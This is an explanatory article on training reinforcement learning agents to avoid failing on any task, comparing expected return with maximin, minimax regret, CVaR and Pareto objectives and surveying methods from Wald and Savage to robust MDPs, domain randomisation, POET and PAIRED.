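# Training reinforcement learning agents to fail on no task: worst-case, regret and Pareto objectives

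## What expected return over many tasks leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts. The return is the sum of the rewards from one episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

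For a long time, researchers trained and tested agents in the same environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained this way often do badly when the environment changes even slightly. Many applications need a single policy that can handle a collection of tasks, where a task is one environment with its starting conditions and goal. A task might be one arrangement of objects in a bin for a robot, or one patient for a medical policy.

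A task distribution gives the probability of meeting each task. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which even the best policy does much better on some tasks than on others. An agent must take five steps along a corridor to reach a goal, and at each step it slips with probability p, which ends the episode. Each value of p is a separate task. The best policy is always to walk towards the goal, and it succeeds with probability (1−p)⁵, or about 77% when p is 0.05 and 17% when p is 0.3.

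### The average and what it hides

Write V(π, i) for the average return of policy π on task i, its score on that task for short, and pᵢ for the probability of the task. The expected return objective is then:

maximise Σᵢ pᵢ V(π, i)

Maximizing expected return means choosing the policy with the highest average score over a fixed distribution of tasks. If there are k equally likely tasks, this average is the mean of the k scores. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) gives this mean as the standard objective for training on several tasks at once.

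Suppose that there are three tasks and that a designer must choose between three policies.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Best achievable return | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Score of policy 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Score of policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score of policy 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Policy 1 has the highest expected return, 0.901, against 0.8825 for policy 3 and 0.596 for policy 2, even though it fails completely on task B. B is too rare for this failure to change the ranking. Switching from policy 1 to policy 3 lowers the return on task A by 0.10, which takes 0.09 off the average, while raising the return on task B from 0 to 0.80 adds only 0.072. The ranking is sensitive to the task probabilities. If B came up 12% of the time, and A less often to compensate, policy 3 would have the higher average. Designers often have no good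 figures for how common the awkward cases are.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, total failure on tasks that make up 1% of the distribution lowers the average by at most 0.01. Real training stops near the maximum average, not exactly at it, so a policy can count as nearly optimal and still score nothing on that 1%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds a theorem on this observation. Corrado and colleagues add that such failures can be expected in practice because agents learn easy tasks quickly and hard ones slowly, while standard training gives each task the same number of interactions.

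Averaging returns is also a problem when tasks differ in scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) note that the best achievable return on one task can be orders of magnitude larger than on another, in which case the plain average mostly measures performance on the tasks with large returns. They argue that rescaling each score helps, but that the average over a large enough set of tasks still hides failures on small parts of the set.

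The choice of objective would not matter if one policy could do as well as possible on every task. A policy that scored 1, 1 and 0.2 would have an expected return of 0.992 and would also rank first under every alternative below. Such a policy may be unavailable because the agent cannot tell which task it faces, the network is too small, the tasks conflict, or training ends too early.

### Other ways to rank the same three policies

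The next table gives the value of each policy under four objectives, with the winner in bold. For the largest regret, lower is better.

| | Expected return | Worst score | Largest regret | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | **0.901** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Policy 2 | 0.596 | **0.20** | 0.40 | 0.560 |
| Policy 3 | 0.8825 | 0.05 | **0.20** | **0.725** |

**Maximin**, a rule that decision theorists were already debating in the 1950s, means choosing the policy whose lowest score on any task is highest:

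maximise minᵢ V(π, i)

The maximin formula does not include the task probabilities. Policy 2 is best under maximin, with a worst score of 0.20, because no policy can score more than 0.2 on task C. Compared with policy 3, policy 2 scores 0.15 higher on task C, which comes up one time in a hundred, but 0.30 lower on task A and 0.20 lower on task B. Without task C, policy 3 would be best under maximin as well.

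If we add an impossible fourth task, on which every policy scores 0, the worst score of all three policies is 0 and maximin no longer separates them. Stooke and colleagues reject the worst score as a training target because it gives no learning signal if some tasks are impossible or extremely hard. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, make the same point with medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example in which maximin prefers a policy that earns 0 on both of two tasks to one that earns 100 on one and −1 on the other.

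**Regret** is the best achievable return on a task minus the policy's score there:

regret(π, i) = best(i) − V(π, i)

**Minimax regret** means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any task is smallest:

minimise maxᵢ regret(π, i)

Policy 1 has regrets of 0, 1 and 0.10 on the three tasks, policy 2 has 0.40, 0.40 and 0, and policy 3 has 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Policy 3 is therefore best, with a maximum regret of 0.20. An impossible task no longer affects the comparison, because every policy has zero regret on it.

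The objective must use the largest regret because minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising expected return. Average regret equals the average of best(i), which no policy can change, minus the expected return. Minimax regret and maximin can rank policies differently only if the best achievable return varies across tasks.

In a second example from Dennis and colleagues, minimax regret and average return rank policies differently. One policy earns 75 on each of five tasks. Five rivals each earn 100 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth, which is different for each rival. If 75 counts as success, the steady policy succeeds on every task, but each rival has a higher average when the tasks are equally likely, 80 against 75. Under any other distribution, at least one rival still averages 80 or more. The steady policy has the lower maximum regret, 25 against 100 for each rival.

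Regret still depends on the scale of each task's returns. Corrado and colleagues use a related measure, the return gap, which is the shortfall from a chosen target return (zero once the agent reaches the target), and they rescale it to run from 0 to 1 on each task. Dividing each regret in the example by that task's best achievable return raises policy 3's value on task C from 0.15 to 0.75. Policy 2's largest value stays at 0.40, so policy 2 now has the smallest maximum regret. The choice of units is therefore part of the objective, and anyone who reports a minimax regret result should state it.

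**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst given fraction α of tasks:

CVaR(π, α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(π, u) du

Here q(π, u) is the score at quantile u when one ranks the tasks from worst to best score and weights them by probability. At α = 0.1, policy 3's worst tenth consists of task C, with weight 0.01 and score 0.05, and task B, with weight 0.09 and score 0.80. The average is (0.0005 + 0.072) / 0.1 = 0.725. Policy 2's worst tenth consists of task C and a weight of 0.09 from the tasks on which it scores 0.60, and the average is 0.56.

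Papers often use a simpler formula, the mean of all scores at or below the α-quantile. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives both versions and limits the simpler one to continuous distributions. With three discrete tasks, the simpler formula gives the wrong value. Policy 2's 10% quantile is 0.60 and all its scores are at or below that, so the formula returns the overall mean of 0.596.

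Greenberg and colleagues use α to control robustness, with CVaR equal to the mean at α = 1 and the minimum at α = 0. In the example, policy 2 has the highest CVaR when α is below about 0.018, policy 3 from there to about 0.815, and policy 1 above that. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* also gives an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest average return that an opponent could produce by changing the task probabilities, if no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.1, the opponent can raise task B from 0.09 to 0.90 and task C from 0.01 to 0.10, which leaves task A with probability 0. Many training methods for maximin and minimax regret are also based on an opponent who chooses the tasks.

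**Pareto dominance** holds when one policy is at least as good as another on every measure and strictly better on at least one:

π dominates π′ if V(π, i) ≥ V(π′, i) for every i, with > for at least one i

No policy in the example dominates another on the raw task scores, since policy 1 is best on task A, policy 3 on task B and policy 2 on task C. Dominance needs no probabilities or common scale, but it often leaves policies unranked. Stooke and colleagues apply dominance to percentiles of rescaled scores instead of to individual tasks.

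### Objective, optimisation and transfer

An argument about a training method can concern any of three questions, which have to be answered separately. The first, about the objective, is which policy ranks highest and whether that is the policy we want. The second, about optimisation, is whether training finds a policy that ranks near the top. The third, about transfer, is whether such a policy also does well on tasks outside the training set.

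The example so far assumes that the scores are known and that the choice is between three finished policies. In real training, the scores are noisy estimates from a limited number of episodes, and the best achievable return, which is needed to calculate regret, is usually unknown. Training can also fall short of the objective because of the optimisation method. Greenberg and colleagues trained agents for the same CVaR objective in two ways. One method discarded every task in a batch except the worst fraction, and the other learned which tasks were hard and sampled those more often. On a group of simulated control problems, the discarding method entirely failed to learn, while the sampling method consistently made the returns more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that their regret-based methods did not always reach a minimax regret policy. In a maze game with keys and chests, sampling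 tasks at random beat one method that had to estimate the best achievable return from past play.

Measuring transfer requires testing the agent on tasks it has not trained on. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated tasks, the usual procedure is to train on 200 tasks per game for 25 million steps and then test on the full distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training and test averages. Kirk and colleagues warn that the gap is a weak measure by itself, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

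An agent can do well in training by recognising individual tasks and memorising what works in each. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, looked for signs of this in Procgen agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks. A linear classifier could identify the current task, out of 200, from an agent's internal representation with 49% accuracy. More training tasks make memorising harder, and a program can generate any number of them, but the generated tasks may not resemble the ones that matter. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm produces training tasks by setting an environment's free parameters. Garcin and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind could shift the training distribution a long way and so lower performance on held-out tasks. Their own generator, which imitates a starting set of real tasks, produced agents whose returns on held-out tasks were 1.2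 times those of the next best method. An agent could thus have low regret on every task its generator produced and still do poorly where its designers meant to use it.

For the same reason, a worst-case guarantee covers only the specified set of tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, when the agent can see which task it faces, a policy close enough to the minimax regret optimum stays close to optimal however the probabilities of the specified tasks change. The result doesn't extend to tasks outside that set. In the example, policy 3 has a regret of at most 0.20 however often A, B and C occur, but on a new task D with a best achievable return of 1, its regret could be as high as 1.

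Schnitzer and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee that does extend to unseen tasks. They run a finished policy on a sample of tasks (250 in the corridor example, with 1,000 episodes each) and compute a lower bound, at 99% confidence, on the probability that the policy will reach a chosen score on the next task. The bound holds only if the next task comes from the same distribution as the sample. Kirk and colleagues consider formal guarantees for tasks from a different distribution almost certainly impossible without further assumptions about what the new tasks share with the old.

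## Worst-case rules in decision theory and control, 1950 to 2019

In the early 1950s, statisticians and economists studied how to choose between options when the probabilities are unknown. They used a table with a row for each option, a column for each way the world might be, and a payoff in each cell. If the rows are policies and the columns are tasks, this is the table of scores used above.

### Three rules for choosing without probabilities

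The oldest rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely and pick the option with the highest mean payoff. It is usually named after Laplace, though Jacob Bernoulli first formulated the principle of insufficient reason on which it rests. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. For example, one programmer might generate mazes by choosing the number of walls at random, from none to a full grid, while another tosses a coin for each cell. The first would get nearly empty mazes fairly often and the second almost never, yet both could say that they favoured no maze over another.

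Abraham Wald's rule is maximin. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) uses losses instead of payoffs, so the rule becomes minimising the maximum expected loss, which Wald called risk. Wald also interpreted the decision as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The decision maker chooses an option, and an imaginary opponent, conventionally called nature, chooses the state of the world.

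In this game, mixing policies can raise the agent's worst average score. If one policy scores 1 and 0 on two tasks and another scores 0 and 1, each has a worst score of 0. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them averages ½ on each task. Nature can mix too, and its best mixture is the task distribution that is hardest for the agent. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), researchers later applied the same game to a fixed list of tasks.

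Critics replied that nature is not an opponent, and that maximin can mean giving up a large gain in one state of the world to avoid a tiny loss in another. In the earlier example, maximin ranks a policy that earns 0 on both tasks above one that earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Leonard Savage called Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, and objected that in some problems people who followed it would act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they could collect.

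Savage's alternative was minimax regret. If only those two policies are available, it picks the one that earns 100 and −1, because its largest regret is 1 and the other's is 100. A promise of $10 if a particular state of the world occurs, whichever option is chosen, gives a decision maker no reason to change their choice. One argument for using regret is that such a promise leaves every regret unchanged, but can change which option has the highest worst-case payoff.

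### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rules by listing properties that a reasonable rule might have and checking which rules had them. He first set out this approach in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The version published in 1954 lists ten such properties, or axioms. The rules of Laplace, Wald and Savage all satisfy seven of them. For instance, all three rank one option above another if its value is higher in every column, and reordering the columns doesn't change their rankings. Each rule fails exactly one of the remaining three axioms.

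| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicating a column does not change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to one column does not change the ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding an option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |

Two policies, X and Y, are enough to show the first two failures, and a third policy, Z, shows the last.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, Z included |
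|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | **3** | 8 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | **5** |
| Z | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

Between X and Y, Laplace's rule picks X, whose mean score is 5 against Y's 4.5. If task 2 is listed twice, the means become 4 for X and 4.67 for Y, and the rule picks Y. A task generator that produces many near-copies of one task can therefore change which policy has the best average. Wald's rule picks Y, whose worst score is 4 against X's 2. Adding 10 to every policy's score on task 2 raises X's worst score to 8 but leaves Y's at 4, so Wald's rule then picks X.

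Savage's rule picks X when only X and Y are available. Adding Z, which scores 10 on task 2, raises the best achievable score on that task from 5 to 10 and so adds 5 to the regret of both X and Y there. The rule then picks Y, even though Z is not chosen and the scores of X and Y have not changed. In reinforcement learning, a larger network or a longer search could have the same effect by showing that a higher return is possible on one task.

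In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called it a very serious defect that adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones. He also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since it is unclear that dropping from 5 to 3 is as bad as dropping from 11 to 9. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, use a weaker axiom that minimax regret does satisfy, under which a new option can change the old ranking only if it beats every existing option in at least one state. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, does not treat the reversals as a defect and uses them to identify when a person perceives ambiguity. Whether they are a fault depends on what regret is for. Someone who wants to come close to the best possible result on each task has a reason to care when a new option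 raises that best result, but someone who wants a fixed ranking of finished policies does not.

Puppe and Schlag also found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs available in different columns overlap. Suppose one column can contain only 0 or 1 and another only 10, 20 or 25. Maximin then compares options by the first column alone. But a rule that ignores the first column and applies maximin to the second satisfies all the same axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer maximin to that rule. Task C in the earlier example raises a similar problem, although its scores overlap with those on the other tasks.

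Savage later developed a theory that needs neither rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he showed that a person whose preferences satisfy seven consistency postulates ranks options by average utility under their own probabilities. If a designer can supply such probabilities, this is a strong argument for maximising expected return, with very low rewards for outcomes that must not happen. The usual objection is that people often cannot supply them, and that a person who forgot their answers and was asked the same questions again might well give a different distribution.

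### Robust Markov decision processes

Control theorists applied Wald's rule to problems with many successive decisions. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. If these probabilities are known, the best policy follows from the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

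Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for Q and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its starting size.

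In practice, the transition probabilities are estimates. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for choosing a policy when the true probabilities could lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define such a set by a nominal model, which is the best estimate, and a radius σ, which limits how far the true probabilities may be from it. The value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the whole set. The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only by a minimum:

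Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′) V(s′), with the minimum over all P in the uncertainty set for (s, a)

Suppose that an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The nominal average is 8.5. Under total variation, a common measure of distance between distributions, a radius of 0.2 allows up to 0.2 of the probability to move from one outcome to another. The average is lowest, at 6.5, when all 0.2 moves from the best state to the worst. The calculation finds this minimum for every state and action on every pass.

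Robust dynamic programming relies on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the transition probabilities for each state, or for each pair of state and action, can vary independently of those elsewhere. The search for the worst model then splits into small problems that can be solved one at a time. Without such structure, the worst probabilities in one state may be incompatible with the worst in another, so the worst model has to be found for all states together. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even computing the worst-case value of a single policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no efficient method is known.

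Rectangularity also makes policies too cautious. For example, suppose a robot must cross two bridges in a wind that blows all day from either the east or the west. In an east wind, it crosses the first bridge with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. In a west wind, these figures are reversed. Either way, it crosses both with probability 0.45. A rectangular model also allows the wind to blow from the west at the first bridge and from the east at the second, so the worst-case probability of crossing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A robust planner using this model would therefore prefer a detour that succeeds with probability 0.4, although the bridges are better in either wind that can occur.

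The effect of a small radius also accumulates over time. With a total variation radius of 0.05, nature can divert the agent to the worst state with probability 0.05 at each step. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one diversion is about 92%. A designer who chose the radius by considering a single step could therefore get a policy that treats disaster as very likely.

### The theory in 2025 and 2026

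Recent theory is mostly about how much data a robust policy requires. Chen and colleagues consider small, fully enumerated problems with S states and A actions, and a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. If ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best value, learning an ordinary policy takes about SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Under total variation the figure is

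SA / ((1−γ)² max(1−γ, σ) ε²)

and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust policy therefore needs about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one. Because nature can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, the values of different states lie closer together, and sampling noise does less damage.

The result depends on the distance measure. Under the χ² divergence, which is based on squared relative changes in probability, learning a robust policy never takes fewer samples than learning an ordinary one. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, it takes about a hundred times as many. For part of the range of σ, the best known upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)).

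Few real agents have a simulator that can be started in any state. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study agents that learn only from episodes in the nominal environment and use function approximators, such as neural networks, instead of a table of states. They bound the regret, which here means the total shortfall from the best robust value over all training episodes. This bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. It depends on a measure of how complex the errors in the robust Bellman equation can be, but not on the number of states or actions.

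These guarantees assume that nature can only change the probabilities of transitions that already occur in the nominal environment. Without that assumption, learning can require exponentially many samples, because an agent that never slips in training cannot learn what happens after a slip. The theory therefore covers errors in the probabilities of known events much better than new kinds of event.

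### Deep learning versions, 2016 to 2019

Researchers who trained neural networks in simulation seldom solved robust Bellman equations. Instead, they varied the simulator in ways that correspond to the rules from the 1950s. Dennis and colleagues match random variation of the simulator to Laplace's rule and training against an adversary to Wald's.

Randomly varying a simulator goes back at least to Nick Jakobi's work on evolved robots in 1997. The best-known deep learning version is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), by Tobin and colleagues. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, so that a real photograph would look like one more variation. Without any training on real photographs, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which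 was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. Others soon varied masses, friction and delays in the same way to train reinforcement learning policies. The method still optimises an average over ranges that a person chose.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, draws simulator settings from a distribution, runs the policy once on each, and updates the policy using only the worst tenth of the runs, which approximates CVaR at α = 0.1. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained with a single torso mass did well only near that mass, while an EPOpt policy did well across the range of masses from 3 to 9. The method needs more data because nine out of ten runs do not contribute to the update. An untrained policy also fails on nearly every run, and Rajeswaran and colleagues trained on all the runs at first before switching to the worst tenth.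 Discarding runs can still fail badly, as Greenberg and colleagues found in the control problems described earlier.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto and colleagues, 2017) trains a second network as an opponent to the one controlling a simulated walking or swimming robot. The opponent applies forces to the robot's body, for example to a hopping robot's foot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two networks take turns training, each against a fixed copy of the other. The resulting policies coped better than policies trained without an opponent when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, although neither had varied in training. Because the opponent chooses new forces at every step in response to the current state, the game is close to a rectangular robust problem. It stays winnable because people set a limit on the size of the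 forces.

OpenAI automated the choice of ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single fixed simulated environment. During training, it regularly sets one parameter, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and measures performance there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. A separate program worked out which faces to turn, and the trained policy controlled the fingers. On the physical hand, the best policy completed 60% of trials with scrambles that needed 15 rotations and 20% with the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges completed none, but the best policy also trained for much longer, so the ranges may not explain the whole difference. Training still optimised average performance, over a set of tasks that grew only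 as fast as the policy improved.

### Generators that build impossible tasks

A more direct way to apply Wald's rule is to train a generator to build the whole task, rewarding the generator when the agent's return is low. Dennis and colleagues tried this with a generator that placed the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a grid maze. The generator could earn reward most easily by walling off the goal. The longest mazes that the agents learned to solve were about as long as the longest solved by agents trained on random mazes. On two complex human-designed mazes, agents trained against the generator solved one in 10% of trials and the other in none, while agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

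Dennis and colleagues found the same fault in the simulated hopper, where an adversary could twist the robot's joints. To make learning possible, they first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the hopper's return fell to zero and stayed there, and the resulting policy did badly when they changed the hopper's mass and friction.

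Training makes an agent's action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. In a maze with no route to the goal, every action leads to a return of zero, so the agent has no differences in return to learn from, however many episodes it plays. The generator gets its highest possible reward for such a maze, so training does not lead it to build any other kind. Dennis and colleagues therefore designed their method, PAIRED, to reward the generator for the agent's regret instead.

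## Regret and the first trained task generators, 2019 to 2020

Rewarding a generator for regret is one way to stop it from building impossible tasks. Two earlier methods do this without using regret. In asymmetric self-play, one agent sets tasks by carrying them out. POET discards any new terrain on which the current agents do too badly or too well.

### Asymmetric self-play and POET

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. If the environment can be reset, Bob starts where Alice started and must reach the state where Alice stopped. If actions are reversible, Bob starts where Alice stopped and must return to where Alice started. The task is possible in the first case because Alice has just done it,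 and in the second because Bob can undo each of Alice's moves.

Let t_A and t_B be the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take. Leaving out a scaling factor, the rewards are:

Bob: −t_B  Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. In an episode of at most 100 steps, if Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 90 and Alice earns 80. If she takes 40 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 60 and she earns 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot do, and has to find longer ones as Bob improves.

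Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither Alice's policy nor Bob's can improve while the other stays fixed, Bob must know the quickest route between any two states. Otherwise, Alice could earn reward by setting a task that Bob is slow at, and Bob could then improve by learning it. The argument assumes a small deterministic environment, policies stored as tables, and episodes that can start anywhere. It also covers only goals within an existing environment. Alice can choose where in a maze Bob must go, but cannot design a different maze.

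Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, changed the environment itself. Their agents were simulated two-legged walkers that had to cross terrain with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and builds up a list of terrains, each with its own walker. It repeats three steps:

1. It makes new terrains by randomly altering those on which the walker already scores at least 200. A new terrain joins the list only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 there.
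2. It trains every walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries the walkers from other terrains on each terrain, and replaces the resident walker if one of them does better.

Wang and colleagues counted a terrain as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. They took three terrains that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, five times, with the same optimiser. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Without its third step, which swaps walkers between terrains, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest category. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch. A copy on a terrain with stumps learned to stand up, and POET later moved that upright walker back to the flat ground, where it scored 349. The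 crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

POET produces a specialist policy for each terrain rather than one policy for all of them. It also relies on thresholds that people chose for this particular walker. Dennis and colleagues add that it wastes computation by testing many terrains that it then discards. A run with 20 active terrains took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

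### The underspecified environment

Dennis and colleagues defined the problem that such methods address in general terms. An underspecified environment has the usual states, actions, observations and rewards, together with parameters θ that the designer leaves open. In a maze, θ might be the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point. Setting every parameter gives one task. The parameters can also vary from step to step, as in the hopper experiment described earlier, where θ is the sequence of forces on the robot's joints.

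Unsupervised environment design is then the problem of choosing, for the agent's current policy π, a distribution over parameter settings in which to continue training:

Λ(π) = a probability distribution over θ

In domain randomisation, Λ(π) is the same uniform distribution for every policy π. For an adversary that follows Wald's rule, Λ(π) puts all the probability on the setting where π scores lowest.

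This definition covers nearly every way of ranking policies. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, a ranking of deterministic policies can be written as a ranking by average return under some Λ if it meets two weak conditions. It must never rank policy A above policy B if B's worst return is higher than A's best, and it must rank two policies equally if both always get the same return. Maximin and minimax regret can therefore be written as average returns over distributions that depend on the policy being ranked. Expected return is the special case in which the distribution is fixed.

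### How PAIRED works

PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three neural networks: a generator, a protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to use, and an antagonist, which is a second agent of the same design. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator builds a task, for example by placing the start, the goal and then the walls of a maze.
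2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes of this task.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. All three networks learn from the result. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The antagonist's return serves as an estimate of the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Using its best episode for this estimate makes sense in a maze, where a single success proves that the maze is solvable. When outcomes are partly random, a lucky episode can make the best achievable average look higher than it is.

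Dennis and colleagues also tried training the two players on their ordinary returns and only the generator on regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes, perhaps because each player's regret depends on the other's noisy results. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED in this form.

In the maze experiments, an agent received 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The next table applies this formula to five mazes with a limit of 250 steps. The last column gives the negative of the protagonist's average return, which is the reward of a generator that follows Wald's rule.

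| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Generator's reward, PAIRED | Generator's reward, Wald's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always arrive in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 | −0.964 |
| Antagonist arrives in 25 steps, protagonist does so half the time | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.455 | −0.455 |
| Antagonist arrives in 25 steps, protagonist never arrives | 0.91 | 0 | **0.91** | 0 |
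| Antagonist arrives in 200 steps, protagonist never arrives | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

Under Wald's rule, the generator earns its maximum reward of 0 on any maze that the protagonist fails, even if the goal can't be reached. In PAIRED, it earns nothing for walling off the goal, because the antagonist fails too. Faster solutions score higher, so the generator earns the most from a maze that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist never solves. An easy maze that the protagonist fails therefore earns the generator more than a hard one. Once the protagonist learns the easy mazes, regret on them falls, and the generator has to build harder ones to earn reward.

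### The equilibrium argument

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the protagonist's policy at a Nash equilibrium is optimal under Savage's rule, minimax regret. At such an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof treats the generator and the antagonist as one player, who chooses both a task and a policy for it. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is two-player and zero-sum. In any equilibrium of such a game, each player's strategy has the best possible worst-case result. The protagonist's worst case is an opponent that picks the task with the largest regret and plays it perfectly, so the protagonist's policy must make its largest regret as small as possible.

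The argument fails without its assumption that the generator and the antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. Suppose the generator walls off the goal and neither agent ever moves. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy, because no policy reaches the goal. The generator cannot gain by changing the maze, because an antagonist that never moves fails every maze. The three are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist is useless. The generator and the antagonist could do better only by changing together, to an open maze and a policy that walks to the goal.

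Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task. The protagonist could always bring its regret to zero by copying the antagonist, so at equilibrium the generator cannot find a task on which the antagonist does better. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

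Another theorem by Dennis and colleagues concerns the objective, not the training method. It assumes that every return counts as either a success or a failure, and it has three conditions:

- The best and worst successes differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
- The best and worst failures also differ by less than that gap.
- At least one policy succeeds on every task where success is possible.

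Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy also succeeds on every task where success is possible.

To prove this, suppose successes score between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0, so the gap is 75. The policy in the third condition has a regret of at most 25 on a solvable task and at most 1 on an impossible one. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 75 on that task, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

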